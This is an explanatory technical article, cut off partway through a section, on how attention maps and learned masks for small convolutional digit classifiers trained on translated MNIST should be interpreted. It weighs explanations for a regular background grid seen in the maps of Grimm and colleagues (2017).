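# Interpreting attention maps of image classifiers trained on shifted digits

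## Shifted digits, a small classifier and the maps drawn from it

A map of the pixels that matter to one small digit classifier shows a patch around the digit and a regular grid across the blank background. What has the network learned, given this map?

An image classifier takes in the brightness values of an image and returns a score for each class. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of sums and simple functions. The networks contain thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. Nobody writes down how the trained network reaches its answers. To find out, researchers draw attention maps, images that show how much the network's output depends on each input pixel or region. Despite the name, the network need not contain an attention mechanism, a component that explicitly weights some parts of the input over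 others.

Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017) reported the patch and the grid in *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*. They took the two features as evidence that their classifier works in two phases, first detecting that a digit is present somewhere, then attending to the region around it to identify it. The network could instead respond to combinations of shape and position in a single pass, with no separate step for finding the digit. The grid could also be an artefact of the mapping method or of the spacing of the network's layers. Which reading is right depends largely on sizes, such as how large the digit is relative to the area of the image that one part of the network receives as input.

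### A digit anywhere in a blank image

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels with the digit in the middle. A network can therefore do well by learning which pixels tend to be bright for each digit. In *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention*, Mnih, Heess and colleagues (2014) removed this shortcut by placing each digit at a random position on a blank image of 60 by 60 pixels. They named the task Translated MNIST, with "translated" meaning shifted. They drew new positions throughout training, so the effective training set was 50,000 digits times the number of possible positions. If the whole 28 by 28 frame has to fit, there are 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible positions.

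The task was designed to test a network that looks at one small glimpse of the image at a time, but the ordinary networks trained for comparison show that shifting makes digits harder to classify. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives every value from the layer before, misread 1.35% of centred digits with two layers of 256 units. On translated digits, the same design misread 3.7%, a smaller one with 64 units per layer misread 7.56%, and a convolutional network with about as many weights as the smaller one misread 2.31%.

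Recent papers still use the task, in various sizes. *Translution* (2025) moves full-size digits within 84 by 84 pixels. *Pixel-Translation-Equivariant Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks via Fourier Multiplexers* (2026) places 16 by 16 digits on a 32 by 32 canvas and includes a control without shifts. In that control, a convolutional network reached 99.15% accuracy and a fully connected network reached 96.74%, a much smaller gap than with shifts. So the shifts are largely what make the task informative about how a network handles position.

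For the 2017 experiment, Grimm and colleagues shrank each MNIST image from 28 by 28 to 12 by 12 pixels and placed it at a random location in a blank 28 by 28 image. Mnih and colleagues also made a harder version with pieces of other digits scattered across the background, but each 2017 image contains only one digit, so every bright pixel belongs to it.

A 12-pixel box fits into a 28-pixel row in 17 ways, which gives 17 × 17 = 289 placements. Grimm and colleagues say only that the locations are random. The figures in this paragraph are calculated from the image sizes, assuming that all placements are equally likely, and are not results from the paper. Each of the 36 pixels in the central 6 by 6 block falls inside the digit's box in 144 of the 289 placements, or just under half the time. For a pixel halfway along an edge the count is 12 (about 4%), and for a corner pixel it is 1 (about 0.3%).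 These figures overstate how often the corners contain ink, because an MNIST frame has a blank margin and a pixel inside the box may be blank. Random placement therefore trains the network far more on the middle of the image than on its edges.

### The 2017 classifier, layer by layer

The classifier has three layers, two of them convolutional. A convolutional layer uses filters, which are small squares of weights. It places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel in the patch by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products. It then passes the sum through a simple function, here a leaky rectifier, which leaves positive sums unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The result is the value of one unit. The layer then moves the filter and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the image. The number of pixels the filter moves each time is the stride.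 The values from one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map, which shows where and how strongly the filter's pattern occurs.

The first layer has 10 filters of 4 by 4 pixels at stride 2. The second has 20 filters, also 4 by 4 at stride 2, which run over the first layer's ten feature maps. The readout is a single fully connected layer that turns all the second-layer values into ten scores, one per digit. A final function then converts the scores into probabilities.

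A unit's receptive field is the patch of the image that the unit can depend on. For a first-layer unit it is 4 by 4 pixels, and neighbouring units are 2 pixels apart. A second-layer unit takes input from four first-layer units in a row. The first covers 4 pixels and each of the other three adds 2 more, so the row spans 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 pixels. Neighbouring second-layer units are two first-layer units apart, or 4 pixels.

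The number of units depends on padding, the rim of zeros that many networks add around an image so that filters can reach its edge. Grimm and colleagues do not state which padding they used. Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) give the general formula in *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*: output width = (input width − filter width + 2 × padding) / stride + 1. Two settings are plausible for the 2017 network.

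| Layer | Receptive field | Distance between units | Units, no padding | Units, one pixel of padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 4 by 4 pixels | 2 pixels | 13 by 13 | 14 by 14 |
| Second convolution | 10 by 10 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 by 5 | 7 by 7 |

Without padding, the formula gives an output width of 5.5 for the second layer. If the software rounds this down to 5, the last two rows and the last two columns of pixels cannot affect the output. With one pixel of padding, every pixel can. Padding also increases the readout from 500 weights per digit class (25 positions times 20 filters) to 980 (49 times 20). The network is tiny either way, with roughly 8,400 adjustable numbers without padding or 13,200 with it.

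Each second-layer unit has a 10 by 10 field, so none covers the digit's whole 12 by 12 box. A field could still contain all the ink of a small or narrow digit if the two line up, because the box is the entire shrunken MNIST frame, including the margin. In general, though, the evidence for a class such as 7 is spread across units with overlapping fields, and only the readout, a weighted sum for each class, combines all of it.

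The receptive fields are also large compared with the image. Without padding, a digit box in the exact centre overlaps the fields at all 25 second-layer positions, so no unit in that layer has only background in its field. A box in the top-left corner overlaps 9 of the 25.

### What happens when the digit moves

A function is invariant to shifts if its output stays the same when its input shifts, and equivariant if its output shifts along with the input. In the notation of Mouton and colleagues, where f is the function, I the image and g the shift, invariance means f(g(I)) = f(I) and equivariance means f(g(I)) = g(f(I)). A digit classifier's final answer should be invariant, because moving a digit doesn't change which digit it is. A feature map is more useful if it is equivariant, so that the same stroke produces the same response at its new position.

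A convolution at stride 1 is equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the edges, but larger strides break this. Mouton and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with the input 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 and the filter 1 0 1. At stride 1 the output is 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0, and shifting the input one step to the right shifts the output one step to the right. Stride 2 keeps only every other value, giving 0 1 1 0. Shifting the input one step then changes the output to 0 0 2 2, which is not a shifted copy of 0 1 1 0. Shifting it a second step gives 0 0 1 1, which is the original output moved one place to the right. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) states the rule for any stride: a strided convolution is equivariant only under shifts by multiples of the stride.

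Two stride-2 layers have a combined stride of 4 pixels. The second-layer feature maps in the 2017 classifier therefore shift exactly with the digit only when it moves by a multiple of 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one shift in sixteen. Depending on its position, the same digit can produce up to 16 different second-layer patterns, and the readout has to learn to assign them all the same label.

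The readout also has a separate weight for every feature at every position, so what it learns about a stroke in the upper left does not carry over to the same stroke in the lower right. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the sensitivity of convolutional networks to shifts to layers of this kind. They propose global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average value and so discards position before the final layer. This does not make a network perfectly invariant, because earlier strided layers still respond unevenly to small shifts. The 2017 classifier has no such pooling layer, so any invariance it has must have come from training on digits in many positions.

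*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) sets an exercise that tests whether a network has learned what a shape looks like or only which pixels tend to be on at the training positions. The network trains on plus signs and circles near the centre of 16 by 16 images and is then tested on shapes near the corners. It should do well in the first case and fail in the second. The blank background adds another difficulty. In *Translution*, the proposed layer fell short of very high accuracy when it was trained on centred digits and tested on shifted ones. The paper attributes this to the uniformly black background, which leaves some of the layer's weights poorly trained.

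### Five kinds of map

Sankaran (2026) begins *Saliency Maps* with the requirement that a useful map reflect the trained network and not merely the image. This is harder to meet than it sounds, because a map that outlines the digit looks convincing whether or not the network uses the outline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every map of this type rests on choices about what a pixel's absence means and what the prediction is compared with. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So when a map shows a patch or a grid, it matters which kind of map it is.

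The kind of map that takes the least computation uses a derivative. For gradient saliency, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute how fast the score of one class changes as each pixel's brightness changes. The absolute value of that rate is the pixel's score, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for all pixels. This measures sensitivity to small changes, which is not quite the same as how much the network uses a pixel. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that for a linear classifier the gradient is just the list of weights, so the map is identical for every image. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness. As Sankaran notes, this always gives black pixels a score of zero. On translated digits, it would remove the background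 from the map, including the grid, regardless of what the network was doing there.

Occlusion is a more direct method, which covers part of the image and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability dropped sharply when the square hid the object, and they concluded that the network was localising the object and not just relying on its surroundings. The drop shows that the output depends on those pixels, but not that the network locates the object as a separate step. The size of the square and its step limit the map's resolution. In an example from *Convolutional neural network based decoders for surface codes* (2023), a 4 by 4 patch moving in steps of 4 over a 28 by 28 image gives a map of 7 by 7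 values. Patch size is also a matter of judgement. *Grad-CAM* (2016) includes occlusion maps with squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and uses 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

A class activation map is computed from a network's last convolutional layer. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) starts from a network in which global average pooling feeds one fully connected layer, so each feature map k has a single weight wₖ for a given class. The map's value at position (x, y) is M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y), where fₖ(x, y) is the value of feature map k at that point. Summing M over all positions gives the class score, leaving out a constant, so the map shows exactly how much the last-layer features at each position contributed to the score. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) explains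 that the method requires a network that ends this way, which the 2017 classifier does not. That classifier's readout is still a weighted sum, so its score could be split into contributions from each position, but the weights would differ between positions and the map would have only 5 by 5 or 7 by 7 cells.

A fourth kind of map, the learned mask, is found by optimisation. The mask replaces as much of the input as possible while keeping the classifier's output the same, and the pixels left unreplaced count as important. The procedure requires running the network and computing gradients through it, but no knowledge of its layers. Fong and Vedaldi describe two versions: one finds the smallest region whose removal destroys the score, and the other finds the smallest region sufficient to keep it. Both need something to put in place of the removed pixels. Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour,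 random noise and a blurred copy of the image, while Grimm and colleagues, for their digits, used pixels from other training images.

Finally, some networks do contain an attention mechanism. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, each token assigns a weight to every token and gathers information in those proportions. One extra token, which belongs to no patch, collects the information used for the final classification. Its weights over the patches, arranged as the patches are in the image, form the map that *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes. Each layer produces several such maps, one for each of its parallel attention units, or heads. Each token's weights must sum to 1, so a patch can gain weight simply because the rest of the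 image contains little useful information. Maps can also be drawn from other parts of a transformer, as *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) sets out. A map of attention weights can look quite different from a learned mask of the same scene. For a photograph of a ship in *EXP-CAM* (2025), the optimised mask kept the ship and dropped the waves, while the attention weights also highlighted stretches of sea. That comparison comes from the paper that introduced the mask and concerns individual images, so it is weak evidence of which better reflects what the network does.

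## How a learned mask is computed and what it measures

The patch around the digit and the grid across the background both come from a learned mask. How much they reveal about the classifier depends on the objective used to optimise the mask.

### The objective

Grimm and colleagues train a second network, which they call a Latent Attention Network, to produce the masks. By then the classifier F has finished training, and its weights stay fixed. Given an image x, the mask network outputs A(x), an array with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The procedure then draws a noise image η and mixes it with x, pixel by pixel:

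x′ = A(x) · η + (1 − A(x)) · x

Where A is 0, the pixel keeps its original value. Where A is 1, the noise replaces it, and in between the result is a blend. The classifier processes both x and x′, and the mask network's loss for that image is

loss = average over η of L(F(x′), F(x)) − β · mean of A(x)

The term L measures how much the classifier's output has changed. For the digits it is the cross-entropy, with the classifier's original answer used in place of the true label. If the classifier gave 7 a probability of 1 before the mixing, L is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it now gives to 7. L is then 0 if that probability is still 1, 0.69 if it has fallen to a half and 2.3 if it has fallen to a tenth. The second term rewards replacement, and β sets the size of the reward. A stays near 0 only where replacing the pixel would increase L by more than the reward, so in what follows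 a pixel's importance means 1 − A.

The mask network for the digits feeds all 784 pixels into 100 hidden units, which feed 784 outputs, each squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. It has about 158,000 parameters, at least ten times as many as the classifier. It trains for 100,000 steps with β = 5, using noise images drawn at random from the training set.

Grimm and colleagues describe β as a trade-off. The mask replaces almost nothing if β is too low, so nearly every pixel counts as important, and it replaces too much of the image to preserve the output if β is too high. A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how large β can be before the mask removes the digit. Suppose β is 5 and the mask has already replaced everything outside the digit's 12 by 12 box. Replacing the box as well would add 5 × 144/784, or about 0.92, to the reward. If the classifier then gave all ten digits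 equal probability, the penalty would be 2.3, so the mask would leave the box intact. Replacing the box would improve the objective only if β were above about 12.5.

The paper shows the effect of β only on masks for single photographs, so it's unknown how much the choice of β = 5 affected the digit maps. Values of β also don't carry over between tasks. The paper uses β = 1 for synthetic pictures of tanks and β = 50 for photographs.

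### One network for every mask, or one mask per image

Grimm and colleagues also optimised masks directly, without the mask network. They took one input and adjusted only its mask values to minimise the same loss over 10,000 steps. They did this for photographs, news articles and the tank pictures, but not for the digits.

In principle, a mask network with unlimited capacity would give each image the same mask as optimising for that image alone, because the objective is a sum of separate terms, one per image. A real network has limited capacity, so its masks are a compromise across images. Grimm and colleagues observed that the network's masks followed the classifier's output closely and varied less with the individual input. Masks optimised for one input captured more of that input's details, which they attributed to the easier optimisation problem.

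Their experiment with news articles shows how large the compromise can be. The classifier there receives a count for each word in its vocabulary, and the replacement value is always 0. Replacing the count of a word that doesn't occur in an article therefore changes nothing, so the word's best mask value is 1, meaning unimportant. But for a post about Apple computers, ten of the fifteen words that the mask network ranked as most important do not occur in the post, among them "controller", "memory" and "boot". Those ten scores cannot reflect anything the classifier did with that post, and seem instead to reflect which words matter for hardware posts in general. Grimm and colleagues suspect that the mask network lacked the capacity to do better.

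For a post about PC hardware that had its own mask, twelve of the top fifteen words occur in the text. That is an improvement, but the comparison is loose because both the post and the noise were different. The digit maps all come from a mask network, so they are open to the same doubt.

### A single blank pixel

The following one-pixel example shows how even a perfectly optimised mask depends on the noise. It is a simplification for illustration and does not come from the 2017 paper.

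Take a classifier with a single score. A blank pixel contributes its brightness times a weight w, so at present it contributes nothing. The noise lights the pixel to brightness 1 with probability q and otherwise leaves it at 0. After mixing, the pixel has brightness A with probability q, and the score has then moved by wA. If squared error takes the place of the cross-entropy, the expected cost is w²A²q. The reward is βA/N, where N = 784 is the number of pixels. The loss w²qA² − βA/N is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

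A = min(1, β / (2N·w²·q))

The cap at 1 is there because a mask value cannot go higher.

Suppose β = 5, the weight w is 0.5 at every pixel, and ink covers a fifth of the digit's box. Noise images are training images, so q is a fifth of the chance that a randomly placed box covers the pixel. At the centre of the image, q is about 0.1, the best A is 0.13 and the importance is 0.87. In a corner, q is about 0.0007. The uncapped formula would give A = 18 there, so A is capped at 1 and the importance is 0. A pixel halfway along an edge also has importance 0, and the next pixel inward has 0.23.

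A blank pixel at the centre needs a weight above 0.18 to appear in the map, and one in a corner needs a weight above 2.15, twelve times as much. Where the noise never puts any ink, q is 0 and the pixel's importance is 0 whatever its weight. The weight thresholds rise with β. With w = 0.5, the central pixel disappears from the map once β exceeds 39, and the corner pixel appears only if β is below 0.27.

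An inked pixel has brightness 1, so the noise changes it whenever the noise is blank there, which is most of the time. The formula is the same except that 1 − q replaces q, and the importance comes to 0.99 both at the centre and in the corner. In general, importance depends on the average squared difference between the noise and the pixel's actual value, so a learned mask always measures importance relative to a given noise.

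Gradient saliency and occlusion treat the same pixel differently from a learned mask. The score here is linear, so the gradient used in saliency is always w. Occlusion sets the pixel to zero, which doesn't change the score if the pixel is already blank.

| Test, with w = 0.5 | Blank pixel, centre | Blank pixel, corner | Inked pixel, centre or corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
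| Change in score when set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Importance in a learned mask, zeros as noise | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Importance in a learned mask, training images as noise | 0.87 | 0 | 0.99 |

All four rows correctly describe the same weight. The gradient measures the effect of a slight brightening, even where brightening never occurs. Occlusion with zeros measures the effect of removing ink. A mask that uses training images as noise also measures the effect of adding ink, in proportion to how often training images have ink there. A blank region can therefore appear important in this last kind of map only because stray ink there would change the score, even if the region contains nothing the classifier uses as positive evidence.

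The example leaves out two things that matter in a real network. First, noise taken from training images contains whole strokes, so neighbouring pixels light up together. If two neighbours have weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and always light up together, their effects cancel, so the mask can replace both without changing the score, and both get importance 0. Second, the real classifier converts its scores into probabilities. If the right digit leads by ten points, a shift of half a point barely changes the output and adds almost no penalty. The figures of 0.87 and 0 therefore illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the brightness of any published map.

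### What to put in place of a pixel

Grimm and colleagues propose two sources of replacement values. One is a constant, for inputs with a natural default such as a word count of 0. The other is a random training example, which they call bootstrapped noise and used for the digits. They argue that realistic inputs are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, so random pixel values, unlike a training image, almost never form a realistic input.

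They also found that replacing missing words with a constant, 0, made the masks look better, but the loss then had no penalty for ignoring words from other topics. A religious post would have got a different label if it had contained a lot of hockey vocabulary, and a mask computed with zeros doesn't show this. The blank pixel in the third row of the table is an example of the same problem.

Bootstrapped noise closes that gap, but the inputs still aren't fully realistic. Each noise image is a real training image, but x′ is a mixture of two. It can contain most of one digit and fragments of another, possibly at half brightness, and the classifier never trained on images like that. Its outputs on these mixtures help explain how it normally works only if it processes them much as it processes ordinary images.

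Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show how badly that assumption can fail in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They studied text classifiers and scores that rate a set of highlighted words, such as comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the classifier's confidence when those words are deleted. They wrapped an existing classifier in a second model that recognises whether an input has had words removed. The wrapper returns the original answer for intact texts, and whatever confidence will raise the score for texts with words removed.

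On film reviews, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness by 0.59 on average without changing any prediction on intact reviews. With the wrapper, randomly highlighted words scored higher than every serious method did without it. This isn't evidence that the 2017 maps are wrong, because an ordinary classifier contains no such detector. But it proves that behaviour on altered inputs need not match behaviour on normal ones.

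If masked inputs differ too much from the training data, researchers can retrain the classifier on them, but Hsia and colleagues object that the map then describes the retrained model. Researchers can also include randomly masked examples in the training from the start, so that masked inputs resemble the training data, but this method can't explain a classifier that already exists.

### Masks that encode the answer

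A mask network receives the whole image, so it could classify the image itself and encode the answer in its choice of pixels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this happens in practice in methods where a selector network chooses pixels while a predictor network learns to classify from those pixels alone.

One of these methods, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on MNIST with a single pixel per image. The accuracy comes from the pixel's position, because no single pixel's value carries that much information about a digit. The selector can classify the digit and pick a different position for each class, and the predictor learns which position goes with which digit. The chosen pixel can be plain black background. Jethani and colleagues also proved that this behaviour follows from the training objective. If the image fully determines the class, there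 are at least as many pixels as classes, and the method penalises each selected pixel, then the optimal solution never selects more than one.

To detect such codes, they trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had an even chance of being hidden. Random hiding is unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X has no code to learn. Their remedy, REAL-X, likewise trains the predictor only on images with randomly hidden pixels, so the selector has to choose pixels that such a predictor can use. They also ran a control, BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor together.

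| Method on MNIST | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, another joint method | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X, the control | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

A classifier that saw the full images reached 97.8%. L2X's 11.4% is close to the 10% expected from guessing, as it should be for a single pixel, so the evidence of a code is the gap between the two columns. The control rules out the optimisation procedure as the source of REAL-X's advantage. In a further test, two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, where 1 is best.

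Unlike these joint methods, the 2017 method fixes its classifier before the mask network starts to train, so the classifier cannot learn that a certain spot stands for a 3. For methods with a fixed classifier, Jethani and colleagues raise the other problem of masked inputs unlike anything in the training set. A milder problem, similar to encoding, is also still possible. The mask network can recognise the class and output a mask typical of it, which would fit Grimm and colleagues' remark that the masks follow the output more than the individual input. A reader would then mistake a class template for a record of what the classifier did with this image.

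Masks with intermediate values can also leak information about the regions they hide. In *Bounded logit attention*, Baumhauer, Slijepcevic and Zeppelzauer applied L2X to photographs of cats and dogs, selecting eight patches out of 49. Accuracy was 0.96 with soft masks, whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With hard masks, which keep or remove each patch entirely, it was 0.5, the same as guessing. They take this as a sign that L2X doesn't scale to large networks. Part of the explanation is probably that soft masks let through a faint copy of the patches they are supposed to remove. The 2017 masks are also soft. At A = 0.9, a tenth of the original brightness remains, so the classifier may still receive information from a region that looks unimportant in the map.

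EVAL-X has weaknesses as a detector. Hsia and colleagues built explanations for film reviews using only the predicted label, highlighting the words in each review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per review, EVAL-X still reached 83.7% accuracy, against 92.5% for the original classifier, and with a hundred words the two were practically equal. They counted only a drop of more than ten points as a warning, so these explanations passed. Yet they had built the explanations without examining how the classifier reached its answer. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the classifier, even if words typical of praise are real evidence of praise.

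Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, defined encoding, which the debate had lacked a definition for. An explanation encodes if its choice of inputs carries information about the label beyond what their values carry. Let v be the set of selected inputs, a their values, and Eᵥ an indicator that equals 1 when the explanation selects v. The explanation encodes if the label y and Eᵥ are still dependent given xᵥ = a. The black pixel is the extreme case, since its value is the same for every digit and only its selection is informative.

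With this definition, Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. The guarantee does not hold when the explanation has to be small. They built images from four patches, two coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. If the upper left patch was blue, the label depended on the upper animal, and if it was red, on the lower one. A complete explanation that doesn't encode needs both the colour and the relevant animal. They limited REAL-X to one patch, and on every image it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour that made it relevant. This counts as encoding, because the choice of patch reveals the colour. EVAL-X gave an explanation of this kind a score of −0.41, better than the −0.61 it gave a non-encoding explanation that always shows the same patch.

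Their own score, STRIPE-X, is EVAL-X minus a penalty for the information that the selection carries. The encoding explanation's score fell to −0.87, while the non-encoding explanation's score stayed at −0.61. The penalty is estimated with trained models, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in the estimate can lower the score of a non-encoding explanation. The task was also difficult for REAL-X, which could select only one patch when two were needed.

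Control-flow features are inputs, like the colour patch, that only determine where the relevant evidence is. A digit classifier that first found the digit and then read its region would depend on such features to find the digit. Joint methods tend to drop them because the selector can locate the evidence itself, but a fixed classifier still depends on them. If a mask replaced the colour patch with one from another image, the classifier would use the wrong animal about half the time, and the loss would reflect each changed answer. The 2017 objective should therefore retain the pixels used to find the digit, provided that the noise alters them often enough to affect the loss.

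## The fixed grid in the background and four explanations of it

Grimm and colleagues print each digit with its map underneath, in colours that get warmer as importance rises. Every map has a warm patch around the digit, wherever the digit is. The patch covers blank pixels as well as strokes, which makes sense because ink added in the wrong place can turn a 3 into an 8. A regular grid runs across the rest of the image. It looks the same for every input and is weakest near the edges.

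In a second version of the experiment, they kept all training digits out of the bottom-right 12 by 12 region and retrained both the classifier and the mask network. In the new maps, the grid is missing from that corner.

The patch is easy to explain because a digit classifier has to depend on the digit, but the grid is harder because it lies on blank pixels. The paper gives no measurements of the grid's spacing, its strength compared with the patch, or how much it varies between inputs. It shows one classifier for each version of the data, so it's unknown whether the grid would move if training started from different random weights.

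Grimm and colleagues released the paper as a preprint under two titles, *Latent Attention Networks* and *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*. The citation on coauthor David Abel's website lists it only as a preprint. Neither title appears among the 2018 papers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, or among the 337 papers in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018*. Those lists don't show whether the team submitted the paper there or what any reviewers thought of the grid. There seems to be no published replication of the digit maps.

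Grimm and colleagues explain the grid as a set of detection points. At least three other explanations are possible: ink added by the noise, the stride of the classifier's layers, and a mask network that reuses one background for every input. These three explanations and the calculations below are not in the paper, but follow from how the experiment was set up.

### Detection points

Grimm and colleagues propose that the classifier depends on a fixed set of places where ink indicates a digit. Its weights encode these places, so they are the same for every input. Training would not create such places where digits never appear, which would explain the empty corner.

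This account predicts that the gaps in the grid are smaller than a digit, because otherwise a digit could fall between the detection points. How much smaller depends on the grid's shape. The ink of an MNIST digit fits into a 20 by 20 pixel square inside the frame, and that square shrinks to between 8 and 9 pixels wide here. Continuous lines 8 pixels apart would therefore cross nearly every digit. Separate points would have to be much closer together, because an upright 1 is only a pixel or two wide after shrinking and could fit between two columns of points 4 pixels apart without touching either.

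The paper contains one hint about scale. To test how accuracy varies with position, Grimm and colleagues shrank the digits further, to 7 by 7 pixels, so they would fit more easily into the regions the grid does not cover. A 12-pixel digit was apparently too large for at least some of those regions. This fits the prediction, but the regions could be the margins of the image rather than gaps inside the grid.

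The classifier's design doesn't require a sparse set of detection points. The second layer's receptive fields overlap so heavily that a digit anywhere in the image falls into several of them, so the network could detect a digit by adding up weak responses from across the image. It could still have learned to rely on some pixels more than others, but the detection-point account doesn't explain why those pixels would form a regular grid.

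### Ink added by the noise

Each noise image contains its own digit. Suppose the mask kept the original digit's 12 by 12 box and replaced everything else. If both digits are placed at random, on average 102 of the 144 pixels in the second digit's box lie outside the original digit's box. The classifier would then receive the whole original digit and, typically, a large part of the second.

The classifier never trained on images with two digits, but its readout adds up evidence from all positions, so the strokes of the second digit count towards that digit's class. If the evidence for the two digits were equally strong, each would get a probability of about a half, and the penalty L would be 0.69. The mask can reduce the penalty by leaving some blank pixels in place, which makes the second digit faint or full of holes. The map then shows those blank pixels as important.

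The synthetic tank pictures in the same paper illustrate this. In the training data, clouds appear only in pictures with a tank, and the classifier learned to rely on them. For one picture, the mask gave high importance to the cloud and none to the area with the tank. In a picture with a clear sky and no tank, the noise would sometimes add a cloud and change the classifier's answer, so a good mask would have to mark the empty sky as important. The blank pixels around a digit contain no evidence, but they could be important in the same sense because something added there would count as evidence.

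With β = 5, protecting all 640 pixels outside the digit's box by leaving them in place would lower the reward by 5 × 640/784, or about 4.1. Leaving one in four would lower it by 1.0, and one in sixteen by 0.26. Protecting all of them is therefore worthwhile only if the inserted digits do a great deal of damage, while protecting a sparse pattern can be worthwhile when they do much less.

However, a sparse pattern helps only if the protected pixels matter more than their neighbours. If all pixels mattered equally, protecting one in sixteen would remove only about a sixteenth of the second digit's influence. In the one-pixel example above, equal weights would make importance vary smoothly, from strongest in the middle to weakest at the edges. The noise can explain why blank pixels are important at all, but something else must make the pattern regular.

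Under the noise explanation, the whole background grid must disappear from the best possible mask when zeros are used as noise, whatever the classifier does. As in the one-pixel example, replacing a blank pixel with zero changes nothing, so the pixel's importance is 0.

This test can't refute the detection account, though. Replacing zeros with zeros would also leave a classifier with detection points in the background unaffected, so the grid would vanish in that case too. The result would show only that the grid depends on the noise. Grimm and colleagues accept this in general terms. They write that the noise determines the variation against which a mask measures importance, and they suggest better noise as a way to improve the method. They apply the same reasoning to their masks for news articles, but not to the grid.

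A more informative test would change what the noise images contain while keeping the classifier the same. If the grid serves to break up inserted digits, its spacing should depend on the thickness and size of their strokes. Noise images with larger, bolder digits might then need fewer protected pixels, spaced further apart. If the spacing instead comes from the classifier, changing the noise should make the grid stronger or weaker without moving it.

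### Why the corner is empty

The missing grid in the held-out corner is the most striking evidence for detection points, because Grimm and colleagues changed where digits appear and the map changed to match. But the change affected both the classifier and the noise, which they describe as random samples from the training set. In the second version of the experiment, no training image has a digit in the corner, so the noise has none there either.

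If the noise did come from that restricted set, and if no part of a digit's box entered the corner, then every pixel there is 0 in every input and every noise image, so zeros replace zeros, as in the case just described. The corner of the map would be empty for any classifier, including one with random weights or one that responds strongly to ink there. The mask network's limited capacity doesn't change this, because the best value for these pixels is the same for every image and the network doesn't have to compromise between images.

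An experimenter can learn about the classifier from the corner only by changing the classifier's training set and the noise separately. The table lists the four combinations for an image whose digit is elsewhere. If Grimm and colleagues drew the noise from the matching training set, the maps they report are for the first two combinations.

| Classifier trained on | Noise drawn from | Importance of blank pixels in the corner |
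|---|---|---|
| All positions | All positions | Some, except near the edges |
| No digits in the corner | No digits in the corner | None, for any classifier |
| All positions | No digits in the corner | None, for any classifier |
| No digits in the corner | All positions | None if the classifier does not respond to ink there, some if it does |

Only the last combination tests whether the classifier lacks detection points in the corner. If the grid marks detection points and the corner has none, inserting digits there should not change the classifier's output, and the corner of the map should stay empty. If the grid is instead protection against inserted ink, importance should return to the corner.

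The architecture makes a return more likely. The convolutional filters respond to a stroke in the corner as they would to one in the middle, and most of the readout weights relevant to the corner were trained. Without padding, the receptive fields of nine second-layer positions reach into the corner. Eight of them also extend beyond it, so their readout weights were trained on digits just outside. Ink in the corner would therefore probably change the class scores. The classifier's low accuracy on digits placed there is consistent with this, because the scores can change and still give the wrong class.

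The restriction also changes how often ink appears elsewhere. If no box may touch the corner, 145 of the 289 placements remain. The share of placements in which the digit's box covers the pixel just outside the corner, diagonally adjacent to it, falls from 50% to 16%. For a pixel seven rows down and seven columns in from the top left, the share rises from 17% to 31%. The grid should therefore fade gradually toward the corner and grow somewhat stronger on the opposite side. The same percentages apply to both how often the noise adds ink to a pixel and how often the classifier trained on ink there, so a gradual fade would fit either explanation.

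### The stride of the layers

If the spacing of the classifier's units causes the grid, the grid should repeat every 2 or 4 pixels. It should also change with the classifier's stride, and a fully connected classifier, which has no stride, should produce no grid.

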